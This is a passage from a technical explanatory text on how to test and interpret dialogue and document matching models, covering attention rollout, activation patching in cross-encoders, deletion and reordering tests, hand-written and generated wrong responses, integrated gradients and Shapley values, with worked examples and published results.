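However, this order depends on the equal split in step 2, which is an assumption about the residual connection. If the attention matrix is weighted 0.2 and the identity matrix 0.8, which is closer to the average that Kobayashi and colleagues measured, "drum" gets 0.09 and "lessons" gets 0.13, even though the attention weights are the same.

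Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with a token for unknown words and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout.

The result was much weaker for DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Across 100 examples, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. DistilBERT is closer to a BERT matching model than the small transformer is, so the high figure should not be taken as typical. Abnar and Zuidema also urge caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

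Rollout leaves out the feed-forward networks and the lengths of the value vectors. Averaging also weights every head equally. If one head in a layer connects "drum" across the two texts and eleven idle heads attend to separators, the useful head supplies one twelfth of W. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of the propagation that rollout encodes, as distinct from the exact evolution of the hidden states.

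Rollout also leaves out the final scoring step. Its values are all zero or positive, so a word that lowers the score can be as dark as one that raises it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes the same limitation in image classifiers, where rollout estimates how much each part of a picture contributes regardless of which class scores highest. In the drum example, "lessons" could have a high rollout value because it counts against "What lessons do you want?", and a reader couldn't tell this from the map.

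### From tokens to utterances

Ranking utterances by attention requires combining the values of their tokens. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with words, because BERT splits unfamiliar ones into pieces. Clark and colleagues, whose data had about 8% of its words split this way, add up the attention to a word's pieces and average the attention from them, so that the attention from each word still sums to 1. Adding favors words with many pieces, which in Ubuntu conversations probably include names such as "xfce4".

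Summing the attention weights within each utterance can rank the utterances in the opposite order from averaging them. Suppose a map gives the following weights to a long question and to the reply "okay how".

| | Long question | "okay how" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 20 | 2 |
| Weights | One of 0.06, nineteen of 0.01 | Two of 0.03 |
| Sum | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Mean | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
| Largest weight | 0.06 | 0.03 |

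The question is about four times as important as the reply when measured by the sum, but less than half as important when measured by the mean.

Summing the attention weights in each utterance favours long utterances, even when the weights contain no information. If all 22 tokens in the example had the same weight, the question's sum would be ten times the reply's. It is only about four times as large, so the question gets less weight than its length alone would predict. Averaging the weights favours short utterances, because one important word among many unimportant ones hardly raises the mean. The token with the largest weight in the example is in the question, but the question's mean doesn't show this.

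The sum is more relevant to deleting an utterance, since deletion removes all its tokens at once. It is useful to print the number of tokens beside it, or the sum that equal weights would produce. There should also be a stated rule for whether the sum includes the end-of-utterance marker. If each marker had a weight of 0.10, including it would raise the question's sum by 40%, from 0.25 to 0.35, and more than double the reply's, from 0.06 to 0.16.

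### Replacing activations inside document rankers

Researchers can also find out what a head does by changing its output and observing the score. In activation patching, they run a model on two nearly identical inputs, copy one internal value from one run into the other and measure the effect. This is done within a single trained model, whereas the ablations of SMN and DAM compared separately trained networks. The studies below all concern document ranking, where a cross-encoder scores a passage against a search query.

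In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) examined a 12-layer cross-encoder for web search. (This is a different Lu from the one who developed the spatio-temporal network.) BM25 is a standard search formula similar to TF-IDF, but it gives less weight to each further repetition of a word and adjusts for document length.

They used a refined form of patching called path patching, which isolates the direct route from one part of the network to another. One of their pairs consists of the sentence "Quebec is a small city in Canada" and the same sentence with an extra "Quebec" at the end. The procedure has three steps:

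1. Run the model on both versions and store all the internal values.
2. Run the original version again, but give one head the output it had for the altered version. Hold everything else at its original value, except for the destination under study, which may be a later head or the score.
3. Insert the destination's new value into another run of the original version and measure how much the score changes.

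Lu and colleagues worked backwards from the score and identified three groups of attention heads. In the first nine layers, 13 heads connect query words with identical words in the document and, more weakly, with similar ones. Two heads in the ninth and tenth layers then spread information about the rarer query words among all the query's tokens. Four heads in the eleventh layer pass the result to the opening marker. One of these attends mainly to the rarest query words, and another mainly to common ones.

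Further interventions support this account. When Lu and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 13 matching heads with averages, the mean score of documents with an added query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. They also found that the word embeddings contain a component related to rarity. Editing this component to make a word count as rarer raised the scores of documents that repeat the word over most of the range they tried.

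Lu and colleagues then built a simple linear formula from the matching heads' attention and the rarity component. Across 12 data sets, its scores had a median correlation of 0.84 with the cross-encoder's, compared with 0.46 for BM25. The formula was less successful at ranking. Its median NDCG@10, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the first ten results are ordered, was 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the cross-encoder and 0.36 for a version of the formula with random inputs. The formula therefore captures much of what makes a score high or low, but less of what separates close candidates. They did not analyse the feed-forward networks, which they mention as one possible reason for the gap.

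In one test, Lu and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to a document. The matching heads' attention to the document's words increased while its score fell, so a map of these heads would have become darker as the match got worse. The researchers infer that the weights combine information about matching, repetition and length, and that later parts of the model separate it again.

The opening [CLS] token collects evidence from the query's tokens, though much of that evidence came from the document. A map of the [CLS] token's attention in the eleventh layer would therefore highlight the query words and could leave the matching document words faint.

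*Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result from blocking attention between parts of the input in MonoBERT, a BERT cross-encoder for ranking passages. The table shows NDCG@10 for several blocked attention routes.

| Blocked route | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 |
| From document to opening marker | 0.81 |
| From query to opening marker | 0.79 |
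| From document to query | 0.80 |
| From query to document | 0.79 |
| Among document tokens | 0.67 |
| From everything to opening marker | 0.48 |

A random order also scores 0.48. The model ranks passages just as well when the opening marker cannot attend to the document, so a map of the marker's attention to document words would show connections that the ranking does not need. Blocking most single routes causes only small losses, but those routes may still be useful, because information can often travel by another route. For instance, document content can reach the marker through the query tokens.

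The follow-up by Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, compares three cross-encoders on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of documents. It uses ablation and attribution because the team thought patching would take too much computation at this scale. It finds that transfers from document to query are as important as transfers from query to document, although the 2025 experiment had cast doubt on their importance. It also finds that information about relevance gathers in the query tokens and reaches the opening marker only in the last few layers. Early and middle layers match identical tokens, while late layers match tokens by their meaning in context.

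The smallest of the three models belongs to the same MiniLM family as the model Lu and colleagues studied. According to Vast and colleagues, it seems to rely on signs that a document is irrelevant, whereas the two MonoBERT models rely on signs of relevance. A finding about one cross-encoder's heads may therefore not apply to another, even within document ranking.

The routes could differ in a dialogue matching model because its inputs are arranged differently. A ranker takes a short query followed by a longer passage, while a dialogue matching model takes a context of many turns followed by a usually short response. It is therefore unclear which of the two texts would take over the role of the query tokens. Heads that match identical and similar words would be consistent with BERT-type models' preference for related text, but that is not evidence that a dialogue model contains such heads.

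The drum and piano versions of the conversation would suit patching, since the two inputs line up position by position if "drum" and "piano" are each a single token. One could run the model on the piano version with the response "Have you ever played drum before?", insert one head's output from the drum version and measure how much of the drum version's score this restores. If heads that match identical words restored most of the score, the model would be relying largely on the repetition of "drum".

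## Testing the score by removing, adding and reordering text

Changing the text and recording the new score directly measures whether the score depends on a word. The test runs on the trained model and, unlike activation patching, doesn't require access to the network's internal values, so the same test works for a dual encoder, SMN or a cross-encoder.

### The deletion effect of an utterance or a word

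The deletion effect of an utterance uᵢ is the amount by which the score falls when the utterance is missing:

Δᵢ = g(s, r) − g(s without uᵢ, r)

A positive value means that the utterance supported the response, and a negative value means that it counted against it. The deletion effect of a word w has the same form:

Δ(w) = g(s, r) − g(s without w, r)

If the word occurs more than once, it matters whether one occurrence disappears or all of them.

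How much an edit changes the score depends partly on the starting score. Many models pass a final sum through the sigmoid function σ, which flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose that deleting an utterance lowers this sum by 1.65. A score of 0.99 then falls only to 0.95, while a score of 0.60 falls to 0.22. Comparing the sums before the sigmoid avoids this distortion.

A ranking also depends on differences between candidates' scores. If deleting an utterance lowers all ten scores by 0.1, the order stays the same. To explain why one response beat another, one should therefore subtract the drop in the loser's score from the drop in the winner's.

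Deleting one utterance at a time can miss a repeated clue, such as the word "drum" in u2 and u3 of the drum conversation. The table gives invented scores for the response "Sure. Have you ever played drum before?" from a model that needs "drum" in only one of those utterances.

| Text the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| All five utterances | 0.90 |
| All except u2 | 0.90 |
| All except u3 | 0.90 |
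| All except u2 and u3 | 0.35 |
| Only u2 | 0.70 |
| Only u2 and u3 | 0.70 |
| Only u4 ("Of course.") | 0.10 |

Deleting u2 or u3 alone does not change the score, but deleting both lowers it by 0.55. Separate deletion effects can also overstate the combined effect. If the model gave a high score only when both "drum" and "lesson" were present, deleting either word would lower the score by the full 0.55, and the two effects would add up to 1.10, more than the score itself.

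Testing combinations of deletions solves the problem but takes many more model runs. A context of ten utterances allows 10 single deletions, 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all, and a cross-encoder needs a full run for each. For 40 words, the number of combinations exceeds a trillion.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletion can also test a map as a whole. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced two measures for this in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language-processing models. Let E be the part of the context that a map highlights. With the matching score in place of the class probability that they used, the measures are

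comprehensiveness = g(s, r) − g(s without E, r)

sufficiency = g(s, r) − g(E alone, r)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the score collapses without the highlighted text. Its sufficiency should be close to 0, because the highlighted text alone produces nearly the same score. (The name is confusing, since a low value means that the text is sufficient.)

In the drum example, a map that highlights only u2 has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.20. Highlighting u3 as well raises comprehensiveness to 0.55 and leaves sufficiency unchanged. A map that highlights only "Of course." has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.80. On comprehensiveness alone, the first map scores as badly as the third, although u2 contains a clue the model can use.

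Most maps shade every word rather than marking a definite set. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the results. In a 40-word context, the top 5% is two words. Removing half of a conversation will often lower the score whatever the map highlights, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen words.

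### Cut text as unfamiliar input

Both measures give the model text unlike anything in its training data. Removing u4 from the drum conversation makes the same person speak twice in a row, and removing the word "lesson" changes the last turn to "Can I have a free first?" If the score falls, the model may have relied on the missing text, or it may react unpredictably to broken conversations. This objection applies more strongly to sufficiency than to single deletions, because a few isolated words are less like normal conversation than a context with one gap.

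Replacing text instead of cutting it can keep the conversation normal. For example, "drum" could become "piano" throughout the context, or "Of course." could become "Yes, we have two." But the replacement adds its own content. "Piano" removes the support for a response about drums and also conflicts with it, so the score may fall further than it would if the subject were unknown. Averaging over several replacements reduces the influence of any one of them.

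Another reply is to retrain the model on altered data. If the same kind of text is removed from the training conversations, the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. Ma and colleagues did this with TripleNet, retraining it with one utterance position left out each time. Retraining measures how much useful information the missing text contains for a new network, which may differ from what the original network used. In the drum example, a network retrained without u2 would learn to find the clue in u3. Another option is to leave out random utterances throughout training and then run deletion tests on that same network, but the results apply only to a network trained this way.

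A large deletion effect may be due to unfamiliar input, but not to a repeated clue. When the effect is near 0, a repeated clue may be the reason. Unfamiliar input is a less likely reason, since the score would have to stay nearly the same despite the strange text.

### Context words appended to every candidate

Researchers who tested matching models this way mostly altered the candidate responses, not the context. Yuan and colleagues drew one, two or three random words from each Ubuntu context and appended them to every candidate, including the correct one, without changing the training data. The table gives R10@1 in percent, including results for the multi-representation fusion network (MRFN), another model that matches each utterance first.

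| Model | No added words | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMN | 72.6 | 66.2 | 63.8 | 57.1 |
| Deep Utterance Aggregation | 75.2 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 52.7 |
| DAM | 76.7 | 67.5 | 61.2 | 54.3 |
| MRFN | 78.6 | 65.4 | 65.1 | 58.2 |
| MSN | 80.0 | 70.7 | 66.2 | 64.6 |

SMN drops 6.4 points when one stray word is added and 15.5 points when three are added. DAM does better than SMN at first but falls behind it as words are added. The correct response often falls only one place. With SMN, it ranks second in 12.1% of contexts when no words are added, 15.9% with one added word and 17.9% with three.

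For the four older models, the scores without added words come from the original papers, while Yuan and colleagues ran the published code on the altered sets. Part of the first drop could therefore come from differences between two trained copies of the same model. The later drops don't have this problem. Between one and three added words, SMN loses another 9.1 points, DAM 13.2 and MSN 6.1.

The words that responses share with the context do not fully explain how the models rank them, because the correct response gets extra context words too. Yuan and colleagues do not specify whether all ten candidates receive the same words.

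If every candidate receives the same added context words, a model that simply counted shared words would raise every score by the same amount and keep its ranking. The ranking could still change if each additional match added less to the score. Suppose a model counts at most two matches, and the correct response has two while a wrong one has one. After both receive another context word, the model counts two matches for each, so they tie. Max-pooling in SMN could have a similar effect when two matches fall in the same window.

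Giving each candidate its own random words favours the wrong responses. One candidate might get "dpkg" while another gets "the". With nine wrong responses and one correct one, the most helpful word goes to a wrong response nine times out of ten.

The added words also damage the correct response. "Sure. Have you ever played drum before? Shanghai" is no longer a normal reply, and the networks never trained on replies with such endings. Appending words from an unrelated conversation would measure this damage separately. Appending context words only to the wrong responses would show how far overlap alone can raise a score.

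Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models are very sensitive to small amounts of noise, that long contexts make noise more likely, and that MSN's selectors, which reweight the utterances before matching, reduce the problem. The test supports the first conclusion better than the other two. It adds noise to the responses and never lengthens a context. With three added words, MSN loses 15.4 points, almost exactly as many as SMN, though fewer than DAM, Deep Utterance Aggregation and MRFN, which lose between 20 and 23.

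### Wrong replies that repeat earlier topics

Studying a model's errors on unedited conversations avoids the problem of damaged text. In the customer-service conversation about nuts, SMN and DAM both scored the coupon reply about 0.09 higher than the correct reply about clips. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the coupon reply's overlap with the first six turns, which come before any mention of clips.

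Deleting the first six turns, which would leave only the conversation about clips, would test Yuan and colleagues' explanation. If overlap with those turns caused the error, the coupon reply should lose much more of its score than the clip reply, and the clip reply should then score higher. They report no such test, so their explanation remains a plausible interpretation of two scores.

*Sequential Sentence Matching Network for Multi-turn Response Selection in Retrieval-based Chatbots* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example that is closer to an experiment. A customer confirms a shipping address, learns that the shop still gives free gifts, and asks what the gift is. The paper reports the scores that three replies received from the interaction-over-interaction network (IOI), which uses similarity matrices, and from the paper's own model (S2M), which compares whole-sentence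 vectors.

| Reply | IOI | S2M |
|---|---|---|
| "Wet tissues." (correct) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| A request to check the shipping address | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| "There isn't any free gift", followed by the same request | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The last two replies differ by one sentence, which contradicts the shop's own statement that there is a gift. Adding it still raises IOI's score from 0.56 to 0.98. Xiong and colleagues attribute IOI's error to matching words such as "gift" and "shipping address". The request about the address scores only 0.56 by itself, even though it repeats an earlier turn word for word. Repetition alone was therefore not enough for a high score here, and the mention of a gift, the subject of the last question, made the difference.

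S2M ranks the correct reply first and rejects the repeated request. But the sentence that denies the gift raises S2M's score from 0.01 to 0.91, so the contradiction still lowers the score little. Xiong and colleagues nevertheless present the case as evidence that matching whole sentences eliminates this kind of mistake.

Xiong and colleagues also point to the E-commerce corpus, where a search engine retrieved the wrong responses using keywords from the context. Combining S2M with IOI raises R10@1 by 5.6 points over IOI alone on this corpus, compared with 1.7 points on Ubuntu. The gain is only 1.4 points on Douban, where the wrong test responses also come from a search engine, so keyword retrieval does not fully explain the pattern.

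### A copied utterance among the candidates

Whang and colleagues tested repetition more systematically with BERT and ELECTRA, a language model pretrained to detect which words a smaller network has replaced. For each Ubuntu test context, they swapped one wrong candidate response for a copy of a random utterance from that context. All the text was therefore natural, unlike in the test with appended words.

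They also trained each model with three extra tasks, using five consecutive utterances from a training conversation at a time:

- Insertion: one utterance is missing, and the model has to find its place.
- Deletion: an utterance from another conversation is present, and the model has to find it.
- Search: all the utterances except the last are in random order, and the model has to find the one that originally preceded the last.

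The table gives R10@1 in percent. A plus sign marks a model with further pretraining on text from the corpus.

| Model | Normal test | With a copied utterance | Extra tasks, normal test | Extra tasks, with a copied utterance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.0 | 19.9 | 84.3 | 31.0 |
| BERT+ | 86.2 | 20.3 | 87.5 | 36.3 |
| ELECTRA | 82.6 | 30.4 | 85.4 | 39.7 |
| ELECTRA+ | 86.1 | 32.9 | 87.5 | 43.7 |

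Changing one of the ten candidates lowers BERT's result from 82.0% to 19.9%, but the mean reciprocal rank of the correct response is still 0.561. It would be 0.60 if the correct response always ranked first or second, so the correct response must rank second in more than half of the contexts, presumably behind the copy in most of them.

This weakness barely shows in the normal test. Further pretraining improves BERT's result by 4.2 points in the normal test but by only 0.4 points when there is a copy. BERT and ELECTRA differ by less than a point in the normal test but by more than ten with a copy. Whang and colleagues suggest that one of BERT's pretraining tasks, predicting whether two passages belong together, teaches it to identify related content instead of the next sentence.

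With the extra tasks, the average result rises by 2 points in the normal test and by nearly 12 with a copy. How much each task contributes to the larger gain is unclear, because Whang and colleagues removed tasks one at a time only for the normal test. In that test, the deletion task alone raised ELECTRA to 84.8%, compared with 83.6% for insertion and 83.4% for search. Deletion teaches the model to recognise an utterance from another conversation. Rejecting a random wrong response requires the same skill, so deletion may not be the task that helps against copies.

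Some of the apparent errors are probably acceptable replies. In the drum conversation, a copy of "Of course." would be a good reply to "Can I have a free first lesson?", and copies of many other short utterances, such as "ok" or "thanks", could also be acceptable. But acceptable copies are unlikely to account for a drop of 62 points. A model could also pass the test by using a crude rule against exact copies and still fail on a paraphrase.

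### Hand-written wrong responses

People can write subtler test cases than a copied sentence. Han, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Dataset and Strategy for Building Robust Multi-turn Response Selection Model*, analysed errors in the logs of a Korean chatbot service and grouped the frequent ones into seven types. Five annotators then wrote 200 conversations, each with two correct responses and a varying number of wrong ones. Each of the 2,220 test cases pairs one correct response with one wrong response, so random guessing would score 50%.

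A BERT cross-encoder chose the correct response in 39.4% of cases. The same model reached 86.4% on an ordinary test with ten candidates and randomly chosen wrong responses, where guessing would give 10%. The table gives its accuracy by type, before and after two changes to its training: Whang and colleagues' extra tasks and a correction for word overlap.

| Type of wrong response | Cases | BERT (%) | With both changes (%) |
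|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats an utterance from the context | 400 | 12.9 | 40.0 |
| Adds or removes a negation | 454 | 36.1 | 38.5 |
| Replaces a key word with a conflicting one ("hot" for "cold") | 254 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Uses the wrong tense | 158 | 41.8 | 46.9 |
| Asks for information already given | 236 | 46.1 | 45.9 |
| Stays on topic but does not fit (an umbrella on a sunny day) | 344 | 50.7 | 52.8 |
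| Confuses who does what to whom | 374 | 55.0 | 63.9 |

Han and colleagues correct for word overlap with a second, very simple network. Its only inputs are four numbers that measure how many words the response shares with the whole context and with the last utterance. During training, Han and colleagues add its outputs to those of the main model and adjust only the main model to make the combined result correct. If the second network's output for "fits" is 2 higher than for "does not fit", softmax turns this into a probability of 0.88 for "fits". The main model then needs to add little for a correct response, but it must strongly favour "does not fit" for a wrong response with the same overlap. At test time, Han and colleagues use the main model alone.

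This correction alone raises accuracy on repeated utterances from 12.9% to 26.2% and overall accuracy to 43.5%. The correction targets only shared words, so the gain is good evidence that overlap caused some of the errors. Accuracy on questions about known information barely changes, at 45.5%, which suggests that those errors have a different cause. Even with both changes, overall accuracy is 47.2%, still below guessing.

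Han and colleagues also built a test closer to a working chatbot, in which a dual encoder retrieves ten candidate responses from a large store and people judge each one. BERT's first choice was acceptable in 36.2% of cases, and both changes together raised this to 40.4%. According to their statistics, about 44% of the candidates were acceptable. If so, choosing at random would have done slightly better than either model.

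### Generated wrong responses and later models

Hand-written responses are expensive, so other researchers generated them automatically and added them to the training data. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham, 2021) proposes two methods. The first blanks out parts of a relevant utterance, and a language model fills the gaps using a different conversation as context. The second gives a language model keywords from the right context together with an unrelated conversation. For a question about how long it took to get a licence, the second method produced "We will bring our license and documents."

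The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of versions of a BERT model that classified responses in DailyDialog++ as suitable or not. DailyDialog++ is a set of everyday conversations for which people wrote wrong responses with much the same content as the context. Every version trained on random wrong responses, and most also trained on one other kind of wrong response.

| Additional wrong responses in training | Random test responses | Hand-written test responses |
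|---|---|---|
| None | 89.34 | 77.82 |
| Found by BM25 | 87.68 | 84.42 |
| Filled gaps | 88.32 | 87.45 |
| Written from keywords and related words | 89.31 | 87.02 |
| Written by people | 88.04 | 91.22 |

The additional training appears useless or slightly harmful on the random test responses, but the automatic methods bring a gain of nearly ten points on the hand-written ones. Training on one style of wrong response may partly teach the model to recognise that style, which would explain why the human-written examples do best on the human-written test. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared the models' scores with 1,500 human ratings, mostly of machine-written responses. The correlation was 0.296 after training with random examples alone, 0.348 with human-written examples and 0.382 with the keyword method.

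The models also made the opposite error, giving low scores to valid but indirect responses. For example, someone asked "Will you join us for the concert?" might answer "It is supposed to rain this week." Shared content therefore does not reliably indicate a good response.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *PNEG*, gave GPT-3 a few human-written wrong responses and had it write more, which were nearly as useful for training as human-written ones. They tested BERT models on DailyDialog++, with one correct response among six candidates. A model trained on random wrong responses ranked the correct one first in 86.5% of tests with random wrong candidates and 67.4% of tests with hand-written ones. Training on GPT-3's responses raised these figures to 86.7% and 93.7%, close to the 87.0% and 95.4% achieved with human-written responses.

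GPT-3's examples imitate the same human style as the test, but Lee and colleagues also tried a different kind of wrong response. Like Whang and colleagues, they put an utterance from the context among the candidates, using conversations from Persona. Training on GPT-3's examples raised the share of correct first choices from 31.6% to 68.4%, so the benefit extended to copied utterances. It also lowered the result on random candidates from 81.5% to 77.4%, a kind of trade-off that Lee and colleagues report as an unsolved limitation.

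The first pair of models differ by 0.2 points on random tests but by 26 points on hand-written ones, so they must use the text differently. We cannot tell from an ordinary accuracy figure which of the two a given map describes.

General-purpose LLMs have made a different mistake, rejecting too many valid responses. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, had several of them judge valid and hand-written wrong responses from DailyDialog++. GPT-4 rejected 97.4% of the wrong responses but accepted only 80.4% of the valid ones, and Claude 3 and an early Gemini model had similar results. A small trained model with 66 million parameters rejected 90.3% and accepted 91.8%. These LLMs are several generations old, and a stricter or looser instruction could have shifted the balance, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. They still show that a model needs more than resistance to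 shared words to select responses well. Zhao and colleagues attribute the LLMs' errors to the variety of valid replies a conversation allows.

### Shuffled words and reordered utterances

Shared-word counts ignore order, so reordering the context is another way to find out what a model uses. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) ran the most detailed early experiment, on models that generate responses. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, they trained several of these models on normal conversations and altered the context only at test time. They measured the perplexity of the true response, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. A higher value means a worse prediction.

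The table gives results for everyday conversations from DailyDialog, beginning with the perplexity for normal contexts. All the other rows give the increase.

| Change to the context | LSTM with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 29.65 | 28.73 |
| Shuffle the words in every utterance | +2.82 | +0.15 |
| Remove all nouns | +2.22 | +2.60 |
| Shuffle the utterances | +2.54 | +0.82 |
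| Reverse the order of the utterances | +3.31 | +1.25 |
| Drop the first utterance | +0.32 | +0.27 |
| Drop the last utterance | +4.84 | +2.43 |
| Keep only the last utterance | +4.76 | +3.28 |

Shuffling the words barely affects the transformer, while removing the nouns has a much larger effect. The model seems to rely more on which words are present than on their order, and Sankar and colleagues suggest that it may have learned something like a bag-of-words representation, which ignores order. Shuffled text is very unfamiliar input, so unfamiliarity can hardly explain why shuffling has such a small effect.

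The result depends on both the network and the task. On artificial conversations about restaurant bookings, shuffling the utterances raised perplexity by more than 41 for the LSTM with attention, from a starting value of 1.06, but by only 0.38 for the transformer. That transformer had just two layers and no general pretraining, so it is a poor guide to BERT or modern LLMs.

A generative model may also look less dependent on context when measured by perplexity than by ranking. After "How much is", for example, the next word is easy to predict whatever the conversation was about. A matching model scores the response as a whole, and a small change in its scores can reverse the order of two close candidates. The perplexity figures therefore don't apply to response selection, although the same method can be used to test it.

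A reordering test is informative only if the new order changes the right answer. Wu and colleagues note that swapping the third and fifth utterances of the drum conversation may lead to different responses. The last turn would then be the question about coaches, but "Sure. Have you ever played drum before?" would still be a reasonable reply, so a high score for it would not be a mistake.

The conversation about nuts is a better test. In an earlier turn, the customer asks whether the shop can sell the nuts more cheaply. If we move this turn to the end, the coupon reply becomes appropriate and the clip reply does not, although the context contains the same words. A model that only counted shared words would give both replies the same scores as before.

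### Faithful maps of shallow methods

Suppose a matching model scored responses by shared words alone, as TF-IDF does. A map that coloured "drum" in the context and left the rest white would be faithful to the model. Deleting every occurrence of "drum" would lower the score, as the map implies. The map would also look sensible to a reader, because the conversation is about drums. But the model could not distinguish a good reply about drums from a bad one.

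In tests with copied and hand-written responses, models trained on random wrong responses often gave their highest scores to text that repeated the context. A map of an utterance matched with its own copy could therefore be dark almost everywhere and still be accurate. The fault would lie in what the model had learned, so a better map would not correct it.

In the conversation about jogging shoes, SMN wrongly gives the highest score to a reply that begins "It is not a fake", although the speaker had just called the shoes fake. Without "not", this sentence would agree with the speaker. Both versions share the word "fake" with the context, so a map of shared words would look the same for both. Deleting "fake" from the context might also lower both scores equally.

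In the shoes example, the test is to score the reply with and without "not", changing nothing else. If the two scores were nearly equal, SMN would have made almost no use of the negation, and a map that left "not" pale would reflect the model accurately. If the version with "not" scored clearly lower, the negation did count against the reply, but too little to put another candidate ahead. Han and colleagues' negation cases come close to this test, but they pair each wrong response with both correct ones, which can differ from it in more than the negation.

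## Gradient and other attribution methods for matching scores

Attribution methods divide the score among all the words at once, whereas a deletion test measures the effect of one edit at a time. Many attribution methods use gradients. The gradient for an input number is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly. The software that computes gradients for training can also compute them for every word of a conversation in one backward pass.

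### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Let xᵢₖ be the k-th entry in the embedding of word i. Gradient times input multiplies each entry by its gradient and adds up the products:

attribution of word i = Σₖ xᵢₖ · ∂g/∂xᵢₖ

In a linear formula, the gradient multiplied by the input is exactly what a word adds to the result. A network's score is not linear, and it may have levelled off at the actual input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though the function depends only on x.

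The repeated word in the drum conversation can cause the same problem. Suppose x₂ and x₃ measure how strongly "drum" is present in u2 and u3, from 0 to 1, and the score is min(1, x₂ + x₃). When both are 1, a small change to either doesn't affect the score. Gradient times input therefore gives both occurrences an attribution of 0, and so does deleting them one at a time.

Sundararajan and colleagues' alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from there to the actual input x and averages the gradients along the way:

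IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂g(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient for each occurrence is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, so each occurrence gets 0.5, and together they account for the whole score of 1. This holds in general and is known as completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = g(x) − g(x′)

A sum over discrete steps approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total every time. But a correct total is only weak evidence that any single word's attribution is right, because giving each of 40 words one fortieth of the difference would also pass the check.

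The baseline determines what the attributions explain. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Neither this baseline nor the points between it and the input correspond to real text, so the method, like cutting parts out of a conversation, depends on how the model behaves on unnatural inputs.

A matching model takes both a context and a response, so the baseline can blank either or both. If only the context is blank, the attributions sum to g(s, r) − g(blank, r), the amount that the conversation adds to this response's score. For example, if a response scores 0.90 in the conversation and 0.30 without any context, the attributions sum to 0.60. The baseline could also be the piano version of the conversation. All the words that the two versions share would then get exactly 0, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is 0 for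 them, and "drum" would get the entire difference in score.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that has all of a list of desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give other conditions under which the method is unique.

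### Shapley values over three utterances

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint profit among the players. Here the players are utterances. Start with an empty context, add the utterances one by one in some order, and record how much each addition changes the score. An utterance's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For n utterances, with v(T) as the score when the model receives only the utterances in the set T, this equals

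φᵢ = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × (v(T with uᵢ) − v(T))

where the sum runs over all sets T that do not contain uᵢ and |T| is the number of utterances in T.

This example uses only u2, u3 and u5 of the drum conversation. Both u2 and u3 mention drums, and u5 asks for a free first lesson. The following scores for "Sure. Have you ever played drum before?" are invented.

| Utterances the model receives | Score |
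|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| u5 | 0.35 |
| u2, u3 or both | 0.70 |
| u5 together with u2, u3 or both | 0.90 |

Three utterances have six possible orders.

| Order | Change from u2 | Change from u3 | Change from u5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u2, u3, u5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| u2, u5, u3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| u3, u2, u5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| u3, u5, u2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| u5, u2, u3 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.25 |
| u5, u3, u2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
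| Average | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The averages add up to 0.80, the difference between the score with the full context and the score without any. Both u2 and u3 get credit, so the Shapley values show the repeated clue, which deleting one utterance at a time does not.

Shapley values also split the credit for a repeated clue among the utterances that contain it. If a third utterance mentioned drums and was just as redundant, each of the three would get about 0.20, slightly less than the 0.21 for u5, the request for a lesson. u5 would then rank first, although the model would depend on the subject of drums as much as before. Ranking utterances by Shapley value can therefore understate the importance of a clue that the speakers repeat.

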